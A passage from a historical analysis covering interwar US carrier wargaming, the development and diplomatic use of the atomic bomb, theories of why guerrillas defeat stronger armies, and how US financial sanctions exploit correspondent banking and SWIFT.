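Friedman adds that the British ordered fewer naval aircraft because they limited a carrier's capacity to the planes that fitted in its hangar, while the Americans also parked planes on deck. The smaller orders gave manufacturers little reason to invest in high-performance naval designs. Education mattered too. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Friedman notes that British staff students of the 1930s heard one lecture on naval aviation and played one game, which simulated part of the plan for war in the Far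 East.

The difference was due partly to luck and partly to sensible British planning for a different war. The Washington Treaty let each navy convert two large warships into carriers. The Americans happened to have two enormous unfinished battlecruisers, while the British had only smaller hulls. The British also expected to fight in European waters, within range of land-based bombers, so they put armour around the hangars of their later carriers. The armour meant the ships carried fewer aircraft, but it resisted Japanese suicide planes better in 1945 than the American wooden decks did.

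Japan's navy kept control of its own aircraft, yet it did not adopt American deck parking or build up reserves of pilots. The British navy's loss of its air arm therefore cannot be the whole reason why Britain did neither. Japan also had no games like those at Newport, but it assembled the massed carrier force that attacked Pearl Harbor, so gaming was only one route to the massed air strike. The games seem to have contributed more to the American navy's capacity to keep fighting after the first battle, through repairable decks, replacement pilots and quick recovery of aircraft.

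### Corrections from outside the game room

The college revised its rules every year and asked the fleet and the navy's technical bureaus for comments. For example, the staff lowered the estimated chance of a hit after bombing trials showed how hard it was to hit a moving ship. The model was useful for carriers largely because people who were not playing it kept changing it. Under the 1923 rules, aircraft landed every two minutes and crews could not repair decks, and players would have become expert in fighting that way if the staff had kept those rules.

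The corrections were not wholly independent of the games, because umpires in the fleet exercises used the games' damage rules. An exercise could test how fast planes landed or whether scouts found the enemy, but not what a bomb would do to a carrier. The staff also kept some errors for years. They had overestimated the muzzle velocity of Britain's main battleship gun, and on that basis Sims announced in 1922 that the Washington Treaty left the American fleet inferior. In 1930 Reeves, by then an admiral, was still finding inconsistent figures for the same gun in the college's work.

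Players at Newport often faced night torpedo attacks by Orange and believed they knew how to meet them. But the navy seldom practised at night for fear of fatal collisions, so this belief went uncorrected, and neither the players nor the staff learned how confusing such a battle would be. The Japanese did practise at night, and in the Solomon Islands in 1942 and 1943 they inflicted heavy losses on American ships after dark.

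## The atomic bomb, 1938–1949

Unlike carrier warfare, which officers worked out using a weapon that already existed, the atomic bomb started from a laboratory result that nobody had sought for military reasons. At the end of 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Friedrich Strassmann fired neutrons, uncharged particles from the atomic nucleus, at uranium and found barium, a much lighter element, among the products. Lise Meitner, a colleague who had fled to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch realised that the uranium nucleus had split in two, and named the process fission. Less than seven years later the United States destroyed two Japanese cities with fission bombs, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own.

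### What Frisch and Peierls saw

Each fission releases millions of times as much energy as a chemical reaction, along with two or three neutrons. If those neutrons split more nuclei, a chain reaction follows. According to Nagamiya (2026), in *The Atomic Bomb*, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction as early as 1933 and patented it, although nobody then knew of an element that would sustain one. By the spring of 1939, physicists in Paris and New York were trying to produce a chain reaction in uranium.

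By early 1940, experiments had shown that only the isotope uranium-235 splits readily (Reed 2020, *Piles of piles*). Isotopes are varieties of an element that differ in weight. Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons without splitting. Chemical methods can't separate the two, and nobody had separated isotopes of a heavy element on a large scale. Most physicists therefore thought about ordinary uranium, and expected that a bomb, if it worked at all, would need tons of it.

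Frisch was by then at the University of Birmingham, where Rudolf Peierls, another refugee, had recently published a formula for the amount of pure material that a chain reaction would need, but had not put any numbers into it. According to *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), Frisch knocked on his door in February 1940 and asked what would happen if one used only the lighter isotope, uranium-235. They roughly estimated that an aircraft could carry enough for a bomb, and separating that much no longer seemed absurd, though it would be difficult.

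Frisch and Peierls had no new data, but they asked a better question. They badly underestimated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. In *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Reed (2025) traces the mistake to an overestimate of how readily the nuclei split, which made the bomb look much easier to build than it was. Other physicists later raised the figure, but the main conclusion, that a bomb was feasible, still held.

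### Why a few pages changed policy

Frisch and Peierls wrote *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* as a three-page summary in plain language and a seven-page technical appendix. In the summary, they called the weapon "practically irresistible" and warned that it would probably kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it. They knew of no shelter that would protect people on a large scale. They argued that the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of a similar one, so Britain should start production even if it never meant to attack first. The main use of the new weapon might be to stop an enemy from using its own. This was the logic of nuclear deterrence, five years before anyone had a bomb.

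They also saw that the idea itself had to be kept secret. The physics had been published, so German scientists might already be working on a bomb. But if nobody in Germany had connected isotope separation with a weapon, a rumour might "set a German scientist thinking along the right lines". The secrecy was meant to keep the enemy unaware that there was anything to look for, whereas secrecy about a weapon usually hides its details.

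Marcus Oliphant, who ran the Birmingham physics department, sent the memorandum to Sir Henry Tizard, the head of a government committee on the science of air warfare. Tizard had the physicist George Thomson form a group to investigate, and it became known as the MAUD Committee. Frisch and Peierls could not join it because they were foreigners, though Thomson consulted them.

A comparison with the more famous letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939 helps explain the memorandum's effect. Einstein's letter warned President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible, and Roosevelt responded by setting up a committee, which received $6,000 for supplies. Frisch and Peierls gave officials reasons to think that a bomb was practical, described what it would do, and proposed a cheap next step, which was to separate a little uranium-235 and test it. They also warned that separation would take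 months at best, so a government that waited for proof of a German bomb would start too late.

The MAUD Committee's July 1941 report that a bomb was feasible changed American policy too. The month before, the committee in charge of American defence research had approved only $241,000 of a proposed $583,000 for uranium work. In October Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research, described the British findings to Roosevelt. In November a National Academy of Sciences review estimated that bombs could be ready in three or four years, at a cost of $80 million to $130 million. The time estimate was right, but the cost came to nearly $2 billion.

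### Idea, proof, production and delivery

The figures below come mainly from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* and Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). The Manhattan Project was the American programme to build the bomb, and the US Army took it over in 1942. The division into stages is rough because the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico both did research and built the bombs.

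| Stage | When | People | Cost in dollars of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | February–March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | almost nothing beyond their salaries |
| Proof | 1939–July 1945 | a few thousand, at Los Alamos and the universities | about $144 million |
| Industrial production | 1942–1945 | most of the project's half a million workers | about $1.6 billion |
| Delivery | September 1943–September 1945 | the crews and ground staff for 46 modified bombers | about $7 million, besides the bombers |

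On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, and on 16 July 1945 the project proved that a bomb would work by testing one in the New Mexico desert. Delivery added little to the project's cost only because the air force was already paying for the B-29, a long-range bomber that cost about $3 billion to develop and produce, more than the atomic bomb itself.

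More than 80 per cent of the project's money went to the production plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which separated uranium-235, and at Hanford, Washington, which made plutonium (an artificial element that also splits readily). Los Alamos, the setting of most books and films about the bomb, received 4 per cent. The project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944. Turnover was high, and Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people, or one American in every 250, had worked on the project by August 1945.

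Frisch and Peierls did not foresee this. They thought a separation plant might be too small to attract attention, and described the cost as "certainly not prohibitive". Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, came closer. According to *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013), he reportedly said that the bomb couldn't be made without turning the whole country into a factory, and that the Americans had done just that. The project was expensive partly because nobody knew which method of making the material would work. The government therefore paid for several at once, as well as a set of back-up plants whose product it hardly used.

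### Many countries had the physics

Reed counts about 90 experimental and production "piles", the early form of nuclear reactor, in six countries by the end of 1946. About 60 were in the United States, 20 in Germany, and the others in France, Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union.

In April 1939 two separate groups of German scientists wrote to ministries in Berlin about fission, and by late September the physicist Werner Heisenberg had realized that it might lead to both reactors and explosives. But in December 1941, within weeks of Roosevelt's decision to go ahead, the German army decided to cut its funding and give up control of the work. In June 1942 Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that Germany could not produce a bomb because it had no way to separate uranium on a large scale.

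Historians still argue over how well Heisenberg understood the bomb. Wellerstein thinks this matters much less than the fact that Germany never came near an industrial programme. Reed emphasises organisation more, since rival German groups competed for uranium and control, while the Americans eventually put one general in charge. German scientists also made a serious error about graphite, which the American reactors used. But even a well-run German programme would have needed enormous plants in a country under heavy bombing. Britain, which had the idea first and a better-organised committee, also concluded that it could not build the plants at home because of the bombing and the expense.

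The data behind Frisch's question were available to anyone who read the journals. AI systems now produce original results in science and mathematics, and a superhuman AI with the same data might have asked the question a year earlier. To build a bomb, it would still have needed Oak Ridge or something like it, as the Americans did.

### Hiroshima and Nagasaki

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. The initial blasts killed at least 70,000 people in Hiroshima and about 35,000 in Nagasaki. After Hiroshima, President Truman threatened more such attacks unless Japan surrendered, which it did on 15 August.

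Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, treat this as the clearest case of nuclear surprise, because Japan's leaders had entered and fought the war without knowing that such a weapon existed. But Japanese physicists had studied fission weapons during the war and concluded that no country could build one in time to use it. They resembled the French generals who had considered an armoured attack through the Ardennes and dismissed it.

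The bomb's contribution to Japan's surrender is hard to determine because the Soviet Union invaded Japanese-held Manchuria on the day of the Nagasaki attack. Most of the Japanese cabinet understood by 7 August that more atomic bombs might follow, but they remained divided until Emperor Hirohito intervened. Downes and Glaser conclude that the bombs played at least a significant part, and that it may be impossible to determine whether the bombs or the invasion influenced the emperor more.

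### Four years of monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. It relied on them mainly to deter a Soviet attack on western Europe and to reassure its allies, which allowed it to bring most of its soldiers home while a large Soviet army stayed in central Europe. In 1946 it tried to turn the monopoly into a permanent system of control. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused because it would have had to stop its own programme while the Americans still had the bombs and the knowledge.

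Some American officials had hoped for more. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, expected the bomb to make Soviet diplomats easier to deal with at the London conference of September 1945. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, made jokes about it and conceded nothing of importance. The American monopoly on the bomb did not get the Soviet army out of eastern Europe, or prevent communists from taking power in Czechoslovakia in 1948 or winning the civil war in China in 1949.

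When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, Truman sent B-29s to Britain. The planes he sent could not carry atomic bombs, and an airlift of food and coal defeated the blockade. But Soviet forces did not shoot down the transport planes, and fear of the bomb may have been one reason.

The American arsenal was also much weaker than the word "monopoly" suggests. The United States had about nine bombs at the end of 1946 and thirteen a year later. *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes how the production system decayed after the war and how the country had no coherent policy for using its lead. Truman never tried to convince Stalin that he would destroy Soviet cities over the government of Poland, and he would have struggled to do so even with more bombs. Downes and Glaser find no case between August 1945 and the Suez crisis of 1956 in which any state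 backed a demand for change with a nuclear threat. So the years of monopoly show that having bombs was not enough to produce concessions, but they can't show what an explicit threat would have achieved.

### Does nuclear superiority give leverage?

Political scientists distinguish deterrence, a threat meant to stop someone from acting, from compellence, a threat meant to make someone act. Most accept that nuclear weapons deter, but they disagree about whether having them, or having more of them, also helps a state win a crisis without war.

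Kroenig (2013) studied 52 pairs of opponents in 20 crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with more weapons was more likely to win. In his theory, the side that would suffer less in a nuclear war can accept a greater risk of one, so its opponent tends to back down first. In the same journal issue, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, examined more than 200 military threats from 1918 to 2001 that demanded some change from the target, and found that threats by nuclear states succeeded no more often than others. They argued that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory, and that using them would have such serious consequences for the attacker that a target has good reason to suspect a bluff.

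Kroenig argued on the blog Duck of Minerva that his finding was clear even in simple descriptive statistics. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied on the same blog, in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, that the stronger and weaker sides had won at similar rates in his twenty crises. Higgins et al., in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalysed the data and found that Kroenig's result disappeared under other reasonable ways of coding the cases. With so few crises, a few doubtful coding judgements can determine the result.

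Kroenig's data are not direct evidence about 1945–1949, because both sides in his crises had nuclear weapons. An earlier study by Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal found that states with a nuclear monopoly over their opponent won more often. But Downes and Glaser point out that only about 6 per cent of that study's cases, and 17 per cent of Kroenig's, involved a nuclear threat meant to compel. Both studies mostly measure how nuclear-armed states fare in disputes that have little to do with nuclear weapons.

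Selection also complicates the evidence. Fanlo and Sukin (2023) found that nuclear superiority was associated with victory when the two arsenals were similar in size, but gave no advantage when they were very unequal. They reason that a much weaker state will give way before a crisis begins unless its survival is at stake, so the weak states that do enter crises are unusually determined. This would help explain why a huge advantage can look useless in the record. Some weaker states may also have made concessions too early to be counted. Downes and Glaser doubt this, because large concessions would be easy to see and they know of none.

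Counting only explicit or implied nuclear threats that demanded a change, Downes and Glaser found ten since 1945 and judged three successful: against Japan in 1945, over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and by the Soviet Union against China in 1969. They argue that the nuclear balance should matter most when a threat surprises the target, because a target that expected it would have allowed for the balance before entering the dispute. This plausibly explains why the bomb seemed so powerful in August 1945 and so disappointing at the London conference a month later, when every government had already taken it into account. But the evidence is thin. Only four of the ten threats came as a surprise, and only two of those succeeded. One was against Japan, where the bomb's effect is hard to separate from that of the Soviet invasion, and the other was over Cuba, where Kennedy also made concessions.

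The argument has returned as China builds more nuclear weapons. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) recommends "sufficiency", meaning a force that can survive an attack and retaliate, whatever the size of the enemy's arsenal. It also objects to treating crises as interchangeable data points when particular people and accidents decided how each one ended. That criticism applies to the sceptics' statistics as much as to Kroenig's.

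### How the Soviet Union caught up

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. American intelligence had thought 1953 was the most likely date, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had said it might take as long as twenty years. Many officials believed that the bomb depended on a single secret that the United States could keep. But Bush and the chemist James Conant had warned in 1944 that another country could catch up in three or four years.

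Spies certainly helped. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in Peierls's group at Los Alamos, passed detailed information to the Soviet Union. Groves's security staff opened mail and tapped telephones but, as Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?*, did not catch a single spy at the laboratory. The first Soviet reactor, which started up in December 1946, and the first Soviet bomb both followed stolen American designs, which saved Soviet scientists from exploring many dead ends. The historian David Holloway has estimated that without espionage they could still have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952.

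Knowing that a bomb was possible had a different effect. Stalin had received intelligence about the British work since 1941, and in 1942 the young physicist Georgii Flerov wrote to him that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, presumably because the work had become secret. Yet Stalin approved only a modest programme during the war. He ordered an all-out effort on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. The explosion had shown that a bomb would work, whereas Roosevelt had gambled on the project without knowing whether the money would produce anything. Espionage then helped the Soviet Union spend its money well.

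Neither kind of knowledge removed the need for mines, reactors and separation plants. Wellerstein has seen estimates that the Soviet programme employed about 600,000 people, a share of the population similar to the American one. The Soviets took four years from Stalin's order to the test, while the Americans, with no design to copy, had needed about three after the army took over in 1942. British scientists had learned a great deal about the bomb by working at Los Alamos, but Congress ended the collaboration in 1946. Britain still needed nearly six years from its decision to build its own bomb in January 1947 to its test in October 1952.

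## Guerrilla war against stronger armies

When the United States withdrew its last troops from Vietnam in 1973, it had more than 20,000 nuclear weapons and had won nearly all the large battles. Its opponents outlasted it with a method thousands of years old. Guerrillas fight in small groups, avoid battles they would lose, and live among people who feed them and warn them of the enemy. They give up ground to gain time, and hope the stronger side will tire of the war first.

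### Mao's three stages

The Chinese communist leader Mao set out the best-known version of the method in 1938, a year after Japan began its full-scale invasion of China (*Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*). He disagreed both with Chinese who thought Japan was bound to win and with those who expected to beat it quickly. Japan had the stronger army, he argued, but it was a small country with few allies, so China should prolong the war until those weaknesses began to matter.

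Mao expected the war against Japan to have three stages. In the first, Japan would advance, and Chinese regular forces would fight a war of movement and avoid defending fixed positions for long. In the second, Japan would run short of troops and try to hold what it had taken, while large Chinese forces moved behind its lines and fought as guerrillas. Mao thought they might leave Japan in control of only a third of the territory it had occupied. In the third, China would counter-attack with regular armies. Guerrilla war had the main role only in the second stage. Mao also admitted that China could not win the last stage without foreign support and trouble inside Japan. Japan surrendered to the Allies in 1945 with a large army still in China, so he was more clearly right about the foreign support than about the counter-attack.

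The method works because an occupying army has to be in many places at once. Suppose it has 20,000 soldiers to guard 1,000 villages, or 20 in each. A guerrilla leader with 200 fighters can outnumber the guards of any one village by ten to one. If the army gathers its soldiers into larger groups, it leaves most villages to the guerrillas. It can solve this by sending many more soldiers, but that makes the war more expensive and less popular at home.

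Guerrillas need somewhere to hide, such as a forest or a friendly country across the border, and enough local supporters to provide food, recruits and information. They also have to leave their homes and families within the enemy's reach, which can lead to unbearable losses if the enemy is willing to kill civilians.

### Vietnam

*How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) divides the American war in Vietnam into four overlapping contests. In the first, an air campaign from March 1965 to late 1968, the United States bombed communist North Vietnam to make it stop supporting the guerrillas in the South, whom Americans called the Viet Cong. The North defended itself with fighter planes, radar and anti-aircraft missiles, and never considered changing its aims.

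North Vietnam at first sent regular units into large battles, such as Ia Drang in late 1965, and American artillery and aircraft usually destroyed them. Northern commanders studied these defeats and told their troops to get so close to the Americans that nobody could safely call in shells or bombs. They also put more effort into the guerrilla war, where American firepower was less useful.

In Vietnam, the US Army hunted the guerrillas with large units and heavy shelling, which killed many villagers and turned others against the Americans. The Marines in the northern provinces instead placed platoons in villages alongside local militia. Each platoon patrolled outwards until its area met the next platoon's. This worked, but slowly, and it drew attention to the South Vietnamese government's failure to protect its people.

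In the fourth contest, the Americans tried to break up the guerrillas' organisation, mainly through the Phoenix programme, which killed or captured the organisation's local leaders. Arreguín-Toft considers Phoenix the most successful American initiative of the war, although he thinks it violated the laws of war by deliberately targeting non-combatants. He also suggests that it may have provoked the North into the Tet Offensive, but this is doubtful because Phoenix was only starting up in the second half of 1967.

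In the Tet Offensive of early 1968, communist forces attacked cities across South Vietnam and suffered very heavy losses. But American leaders had been telling the public that victory was near. President Johnson decided not to run again, and the government refused the generals' request for about 200,000 more men. After that, the North reduced its attacks, withdrew some troops and waited for American opinion to end the war. The American force peaked at about half a million, only about 0.25% of the US population, so the limit on sending more was political.

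In 1975, two years after the Americans left, North Vietnam took Saigon with tanks and regular divisions, much as in Mao's third stage. Guerrillas could not have captured the city, but they had helped to keep the war going until the American army, which could have saved Saigon, withdrew.

### Arreguín-Toft's 197 wars

To find out whether Vietnam was typical, Arreguín-Toft collected 197 wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was much stronger. He multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure, since great powers usually have commitments elsewhere. He included a war if the stronger side's figure was still at least five times the weaker side's. In 1965 the United States had 194 million people and 2.5 million in its forces, against North Vietnam's 19 million and 256,000, which gives a ratio of about 50 to 1 after halving.

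He then classed each side's approach as direct if it aimed to destroy the enemy's armed forces, and indirect if it aimed to break the enemy's will. Guerrilla warfare is the weaker side's indirect approach. The stronger side's indirect approach is what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, usually by attacking civilians. When both sides used the same approach, the stronger won 76 per cent of the wars. When they used opposite approaches, the weaker won 63 per cent, and the wars lasted 4.9 years on average instead of 2.7. Opposite approaches also became more common, rising from 6 per cent of the wars in 1800–1849 to 22 per cent after 1950. That rise would help explain why weak sides have won more often over time.

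The result depends on few cases. His appendix lists only 22 wars with opposite approaches, of which the weaker side won 14, and it counts stalemates and unfinished wars as victories for the weak. If he had put four more of the stronger side's victories in this group, the weaker side's rate would have fallen to 54 per cent. The appendix also lists Vietnam as a same-approach war, although the article says he coded it as opposite. It does the same with the French wars in Indochina and Algeria and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Moving all four to the opposite-approach group would help his theory, raising the weaker side's rate to 69 per cent, but the unclear coding of the most famous guerrilla wars in the sample is worrying.

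A more serious problem is that the coding sometimes depends on how the war went. If the two sides changed their approaches in turn, Arreguín-Toft coded only the last combination, so a strong army that lost for years before finding an approach that worked is recorded only with that approach. He also counts a bombing campaign as barbarism if the attacker continued to accept civilian deaths after its own assessments cast serious doubt on the results. Failed bombing is therefore more likely to be coded as barbarism, which his theory expects to fail.

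### Why machines made armies worse at this

In *Rage against the Machines*, Lyall and Wilson (2009) objected that Arreguín-Toft had mixed conventional wars with guerrilla wars and had not controlled for differences such as terrain or type of government. They studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 in which the rebels fought as guerrillas and there were at least 1,000 battle deaths. Great powers won 81 per cent of these wars before the First World War and 40 per cent after it. For other states the figure fell from 80 to 33 per cent.

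A war counted as a win only if the state made no political concessions, so some of the later "failures" were compromises that both sides could accept. Zhukov, who studied almost 200 insurgencies since 1804, found that democracies were more likely to succeed, but that how much the type of government mattered depended on how strictly he defined success.

Lyall and Wilson attribute the decline to mechanization. Nineteenth-century armies bought, requisitioned or stole most of their food locally, so their soldiers dealt with residents every day. They were often brutal, but they learned who held power in a district and who might change sides. A modern army brings its fuel and spare parts from home, lives on large bases and travels in vehicles. It has fewer foot soldiers and hears less from residents, so it punishes the wrong people, some of whom then join the guerrillas.

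To test this, they counted the soldiers per armoured vehicle in each state's army the year before the war. In wars after 1917, the most mechanised group of armies had roughly half the expected chance of victory of the least mechanised group, though the margin of error was wide, from a 7 to an 89 per cent reduction. After 1945, states that used more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, and the rest won 41 of 103. The helicopter comparison is weaker evidence because states may send helicopters to wars that are already going badly. Surprisingly, mountainous terrain made no clear difference.

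They also compared two American divisions in neighbouring parts of northern Iraq in 2003–2004:

| | 101st Air Assault Division | 4th Infantry Division |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 20,000 | 17,000 |
| Soldiers per vehicle | 68 | 10 |
| Patrols a day | 200–250, mostly on foot | 169, mostly in vehicles (by a larger task force that included the division) |
| Arrests a day | 11 | 33 |
| Insurgent attacks | about 5 a day | the most of any US Army division in Iraq |
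| Soldiers killed | 84 | 34 |

In May 2003 the 101st Airborne Division received no tips from residents. By January 2004 it was receiving about 370 a week, which let it raid particular houses. The 4th Infantry Division often could not tell who was an insurgent, and the army's own inspectors found that it was "grabbing whole villages". In getting its information, the 101st suffered more than twice as many deaths as the 4th.

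The comparison is limited because Wilson had served as the 101st's chief of plans, the survey of officers had only 25 respondents, and the 4th held Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's home area, where Americans would probably have had more enemies anyway. Sharqat is a closer comparison because a river divided the city between the two divisions. As violence grew in the western half, which the 4th controlled, the mayor repeatedly asked for the 101st to take over the whole city.

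Much of the guerrillas' advantage was local knowledge of this kind. They usually knew which families were feuding, which official took bribes and which stranger had just moved in, while a foreign army had to learn all this from people who were often afraid to talk. A more intelligent outsider, human or machine, would start out equally ignorant. But an AI that could read a whole country's telephone records might catch up much faster than the 4th Infantry Division did, so how hard this method is to use against an AI could depend heavily on who controls such records.

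### Method or stakes?

Mack (1975) had offered a different explanation in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*: the stronger side loses because it has less at stake. Guerrillas in Algeria or Vietnam could not invade France or the United States. For the guerrillas the war was total, while for the great power it was one concern among many. As the war dragged on, taxpayers, conscripts and rival politicians asked why it should continue. Mack thought this exhaustion came from the structure of the conflict, whatever the generals did.

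Algeria is his best example. In 1957 the French army broke the rebels' network in the city of Algiers, partly by torturing prisoners, and the rebels never regained the military initiative. But the torture and the growing cost of an army that reached 400,000 men helped turn French opinion against the war, and France gave up Algeria in 1962. The war had become a contest over France's right to rule Algeria as well as over control of the streets.

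Mack gives some weight to how guerrillas fight, since those who fight on the enemy's terms will be crushed before anyone in the stronger country tires of the war. He quotes Henry Kissinger's remark that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose". Arreguín-Toft replies that unequal stakes cannot explain why weak sides have won more often over time, because the stakes were just as unequal in the nineteenth century. He adds that American leaders thought their country's credibility depended on Vietnam, so their stakes were higher than Mack's theory predicts.

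Separating the two explanations requires cases where the stakes are similar and the methods differ, or the reverse. The two divisions in Iraq come close to the first kind, since the United States had the same interests in both areas, and they support the explanation based on method. So does the record of weaker states. Many were fighting rebels at home, often with the government's survival at stake, yet their success rate fell even further than that of the great powers. But Lyall and Wilson found that after 1917 foreign occupiers were 59 per cent less likely to win than governments fighting at home, with the era's other main differences held constant. This supports Mack, although foreign armies also know less about the people they are trying to control, which could help explain the difference. A better test would be to measure the stakes before each war, perhaps from cabinet papers, and check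 whether armies using the same methods held on longer when their governments had more to lose.

On present evidence, the guerrillas' method seems to affect mainly whether they survive, while the stakes seem to affect mainly whether a foreign army then goes home. Neither explanation accounts well enough for supplies. Aronson, Huth, Lichbach and colleagues (2015) argue that the rebels' material strength matters in civil wars as it does in wars between states. Lyall and Wilson found that rebels did much better with foreign aid and a refuge across the border, both of which the Vietnamese communists had.

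### How Britain defeated the Boers

The stronger side can change its methods too. Russia fought the Muslim tribes of the Caucasus from 1830 to 1859, and for years lost men to ambushes in the beech forests of Chechnya. It finally cut down thousands of trees and brought up heavy guns to destroy the mountain strongholds.

Britain adapted more quickly in the South African War of 1899–1902. In March 1900 it captured Bloemfontein, the capital of one of the two Boer republics. The Boer commanders were closely divided over whether to surrender but chose guerrilla war, partly because they trusted the British to treat their families decently. The British burned farms, strung barbed wire between thousands of small forts, and moved civilians into camps to stop them from feeding or informing the guerrillas. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children died in the camps, as did many thousands of black Africans.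 By the end of the war, several thousand Boers were serving with the British, many as scouts, giving the army some of the local knowledge it had lacked.

The Boers surrendered in May 1902. The war had provoked strong opposition in Britain, as Mack would expect, but the government kept fighting because it believed it was protecting the sea route to India. But within five years Britain restored self-government to the Transvaal, the larger of the two republics, and in 1910 the former Boer general Louis Botha became the first prime minister of a united South Africa.

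## Financial sanctions and export controls

Since the 2000s the United States has often put pressure on its enemies without sending an army, by getting foreign banks to stop handling their money. A financial sanction is a government order that forbids banks and companies from dealing with a named person, firm or country. An export control requires sellers to get a licence before they ship certain goods abroad. Both are old, but after 2001 American officials realised that private banks had built a payment system that the United States could monitor and shut its enemies out of.

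### How a bank sends dollars abroad

When a customer pays a foreign supplier, the banks change the balances in accounts they hold with one another. A bank that holds such an account for a foreign bank is its correspondent. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago gives the example of a Belarusian fertiliser producer that sells to a customer in Azerbaijan and wants to be paid in dollars. The customer's bank has a dollar account at JPMorgan Chase, and the producer's bank has one at Citibank. JPMorgan takes the money out of one account, Citibank adds it to the other, and the two American banks settle through their own accounts at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Bankers call this dollar clearing. Both correspondents have to obey American law, even though neither company is American.

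The banks also have to send each other instructions. Most international instructions travel through SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels owned by more than 2,400 financial institutions. *International Financial Messaging Systems* (Wong and Nelson, 2021) explains that SWIFT carries messages and does not move money. It carried 8.4 billion messages in 2019.

A government can therefore shut out a bank in two ways. If the United States sanctions the Belarusian bank, Citibank will probably close its account, and the bank will have to look for a longer and more expensive chain of banks outside America to pass dollars along. If SWIFT disconnects the bank, it may keep its accounts, but it will have to arrange payments by a slower and less secure method, such as fax.

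Both methods leave gaps. A Becker Friedman Institute study found that, among banks that reported any correspondents, the share with a dollar correspondent fell from 87 per cent before sanctions to 28 per cent afterwards, and the share with a euro correspondent fell from 85 to 22 per cent. Sanctioned banks also lost some yuan correspondents, although China had not sanctioned them.

### Why networks have hubs

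Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponised interdependence* that so much of the world's money passes through so few places because economic networks tend to grow hubs, members with far more connections than the rest. Many scholars had instead expected globalisation to spread power around, since everyone would depend on everyone else. Hubs grow because newcomers prefer to connect to whoever is already well connected, and because a payment system becomes more useful to each member as others join. They are also efficient. Connecting 11,000 banks directly to one another would take about 60 million links, while connecting each of them to one central system takes 11,000. Once a hub is established, even a better rival struggles to replace it, because no bank wants to move before the others do.

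SWIFT grew in this way. In the early 1970s the bank now called Citibank was developing its own messaging system, and its competitors feared having to depend on it. European and American banks founded SWIFT in 1973 and put the headquarters in Belgium to stay out of the rivalry between London and New York. About 500 firms used it in 1977. By 2016 some 11,000 institutions did, and the banks had all come to depend on it.

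A government with legal authority over a hub gains two powers. It can watch the traffic, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could see every inmate. It can also cut users off, which they call the chokepoint effect. A chokepoint is a place that most traffic must pass through and that one state can close. The government also needs suitable laws and agencies to use these powers. The United States collected vast amounts of foreign internet traffic as it passed through American companies, but it had few legal tools to make those companies cut other countries off, and for years it did not want to. A government can't gain these powers over the oil market, which has so many sellers that no hub controls it.

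### How officials came to see payments as a weapon

The idea is older than SWIFT. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the world's telegraph cables, and its officials planned to use them to disrupt an enemy's economy. SWIFT's founders, however, were trying to save time and money. In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked to see SWIFT's records. SWIFT refused, arguing that it was like a telephone company, but its former chief Lenny Schrank later said that this was when it began to "think the unthinkable". After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the records. SWIFT kept a full copy in Virginia, which made it hard to refuse, and the Treasury secretly used the records for years to trace terrorists' money.

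The idea of using foreign banks to cut a country off came from Stuart Levey, the Treasury official in charge of financial intelligence. According to *Stuart Levey's War* (Wright 2008), he was having breakfast in Bahrain in January 2006 when he read that a big Swiss bank had stopped doing business with Iran. The bank was probably UBS, which cut off all dealings with Iran early that year, according to the international business organisation ICC (2006). American sanctions on Iran had kept falling short because other countries went on trading with it. But if a private bank could decide that Iran was not worth the risk, the United States could try to persuade other banks to do the same, whatever their governments thought.

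Levey explained the plan to Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, on a flight home from the Middle East, and she backed it. He then made more than 80 foreign visits and talked to more than 60 banks. He showed them intelligence about payments to militant groups and warned them about the risk to their reputations. The Treasury also barred Iran's largest banks from the American financial system one after another. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson said that the United States never threatened foreign banks, but foreign bankers told Wright that the threat was always implicit. A bank that lost access to dollars would lose far more than it could earn in Iran. A US Treasury official recalled that in September 2006 only a handful of major banks had left Iran or greatly reduced their business there. By November 2008 more than 80 had cut back.

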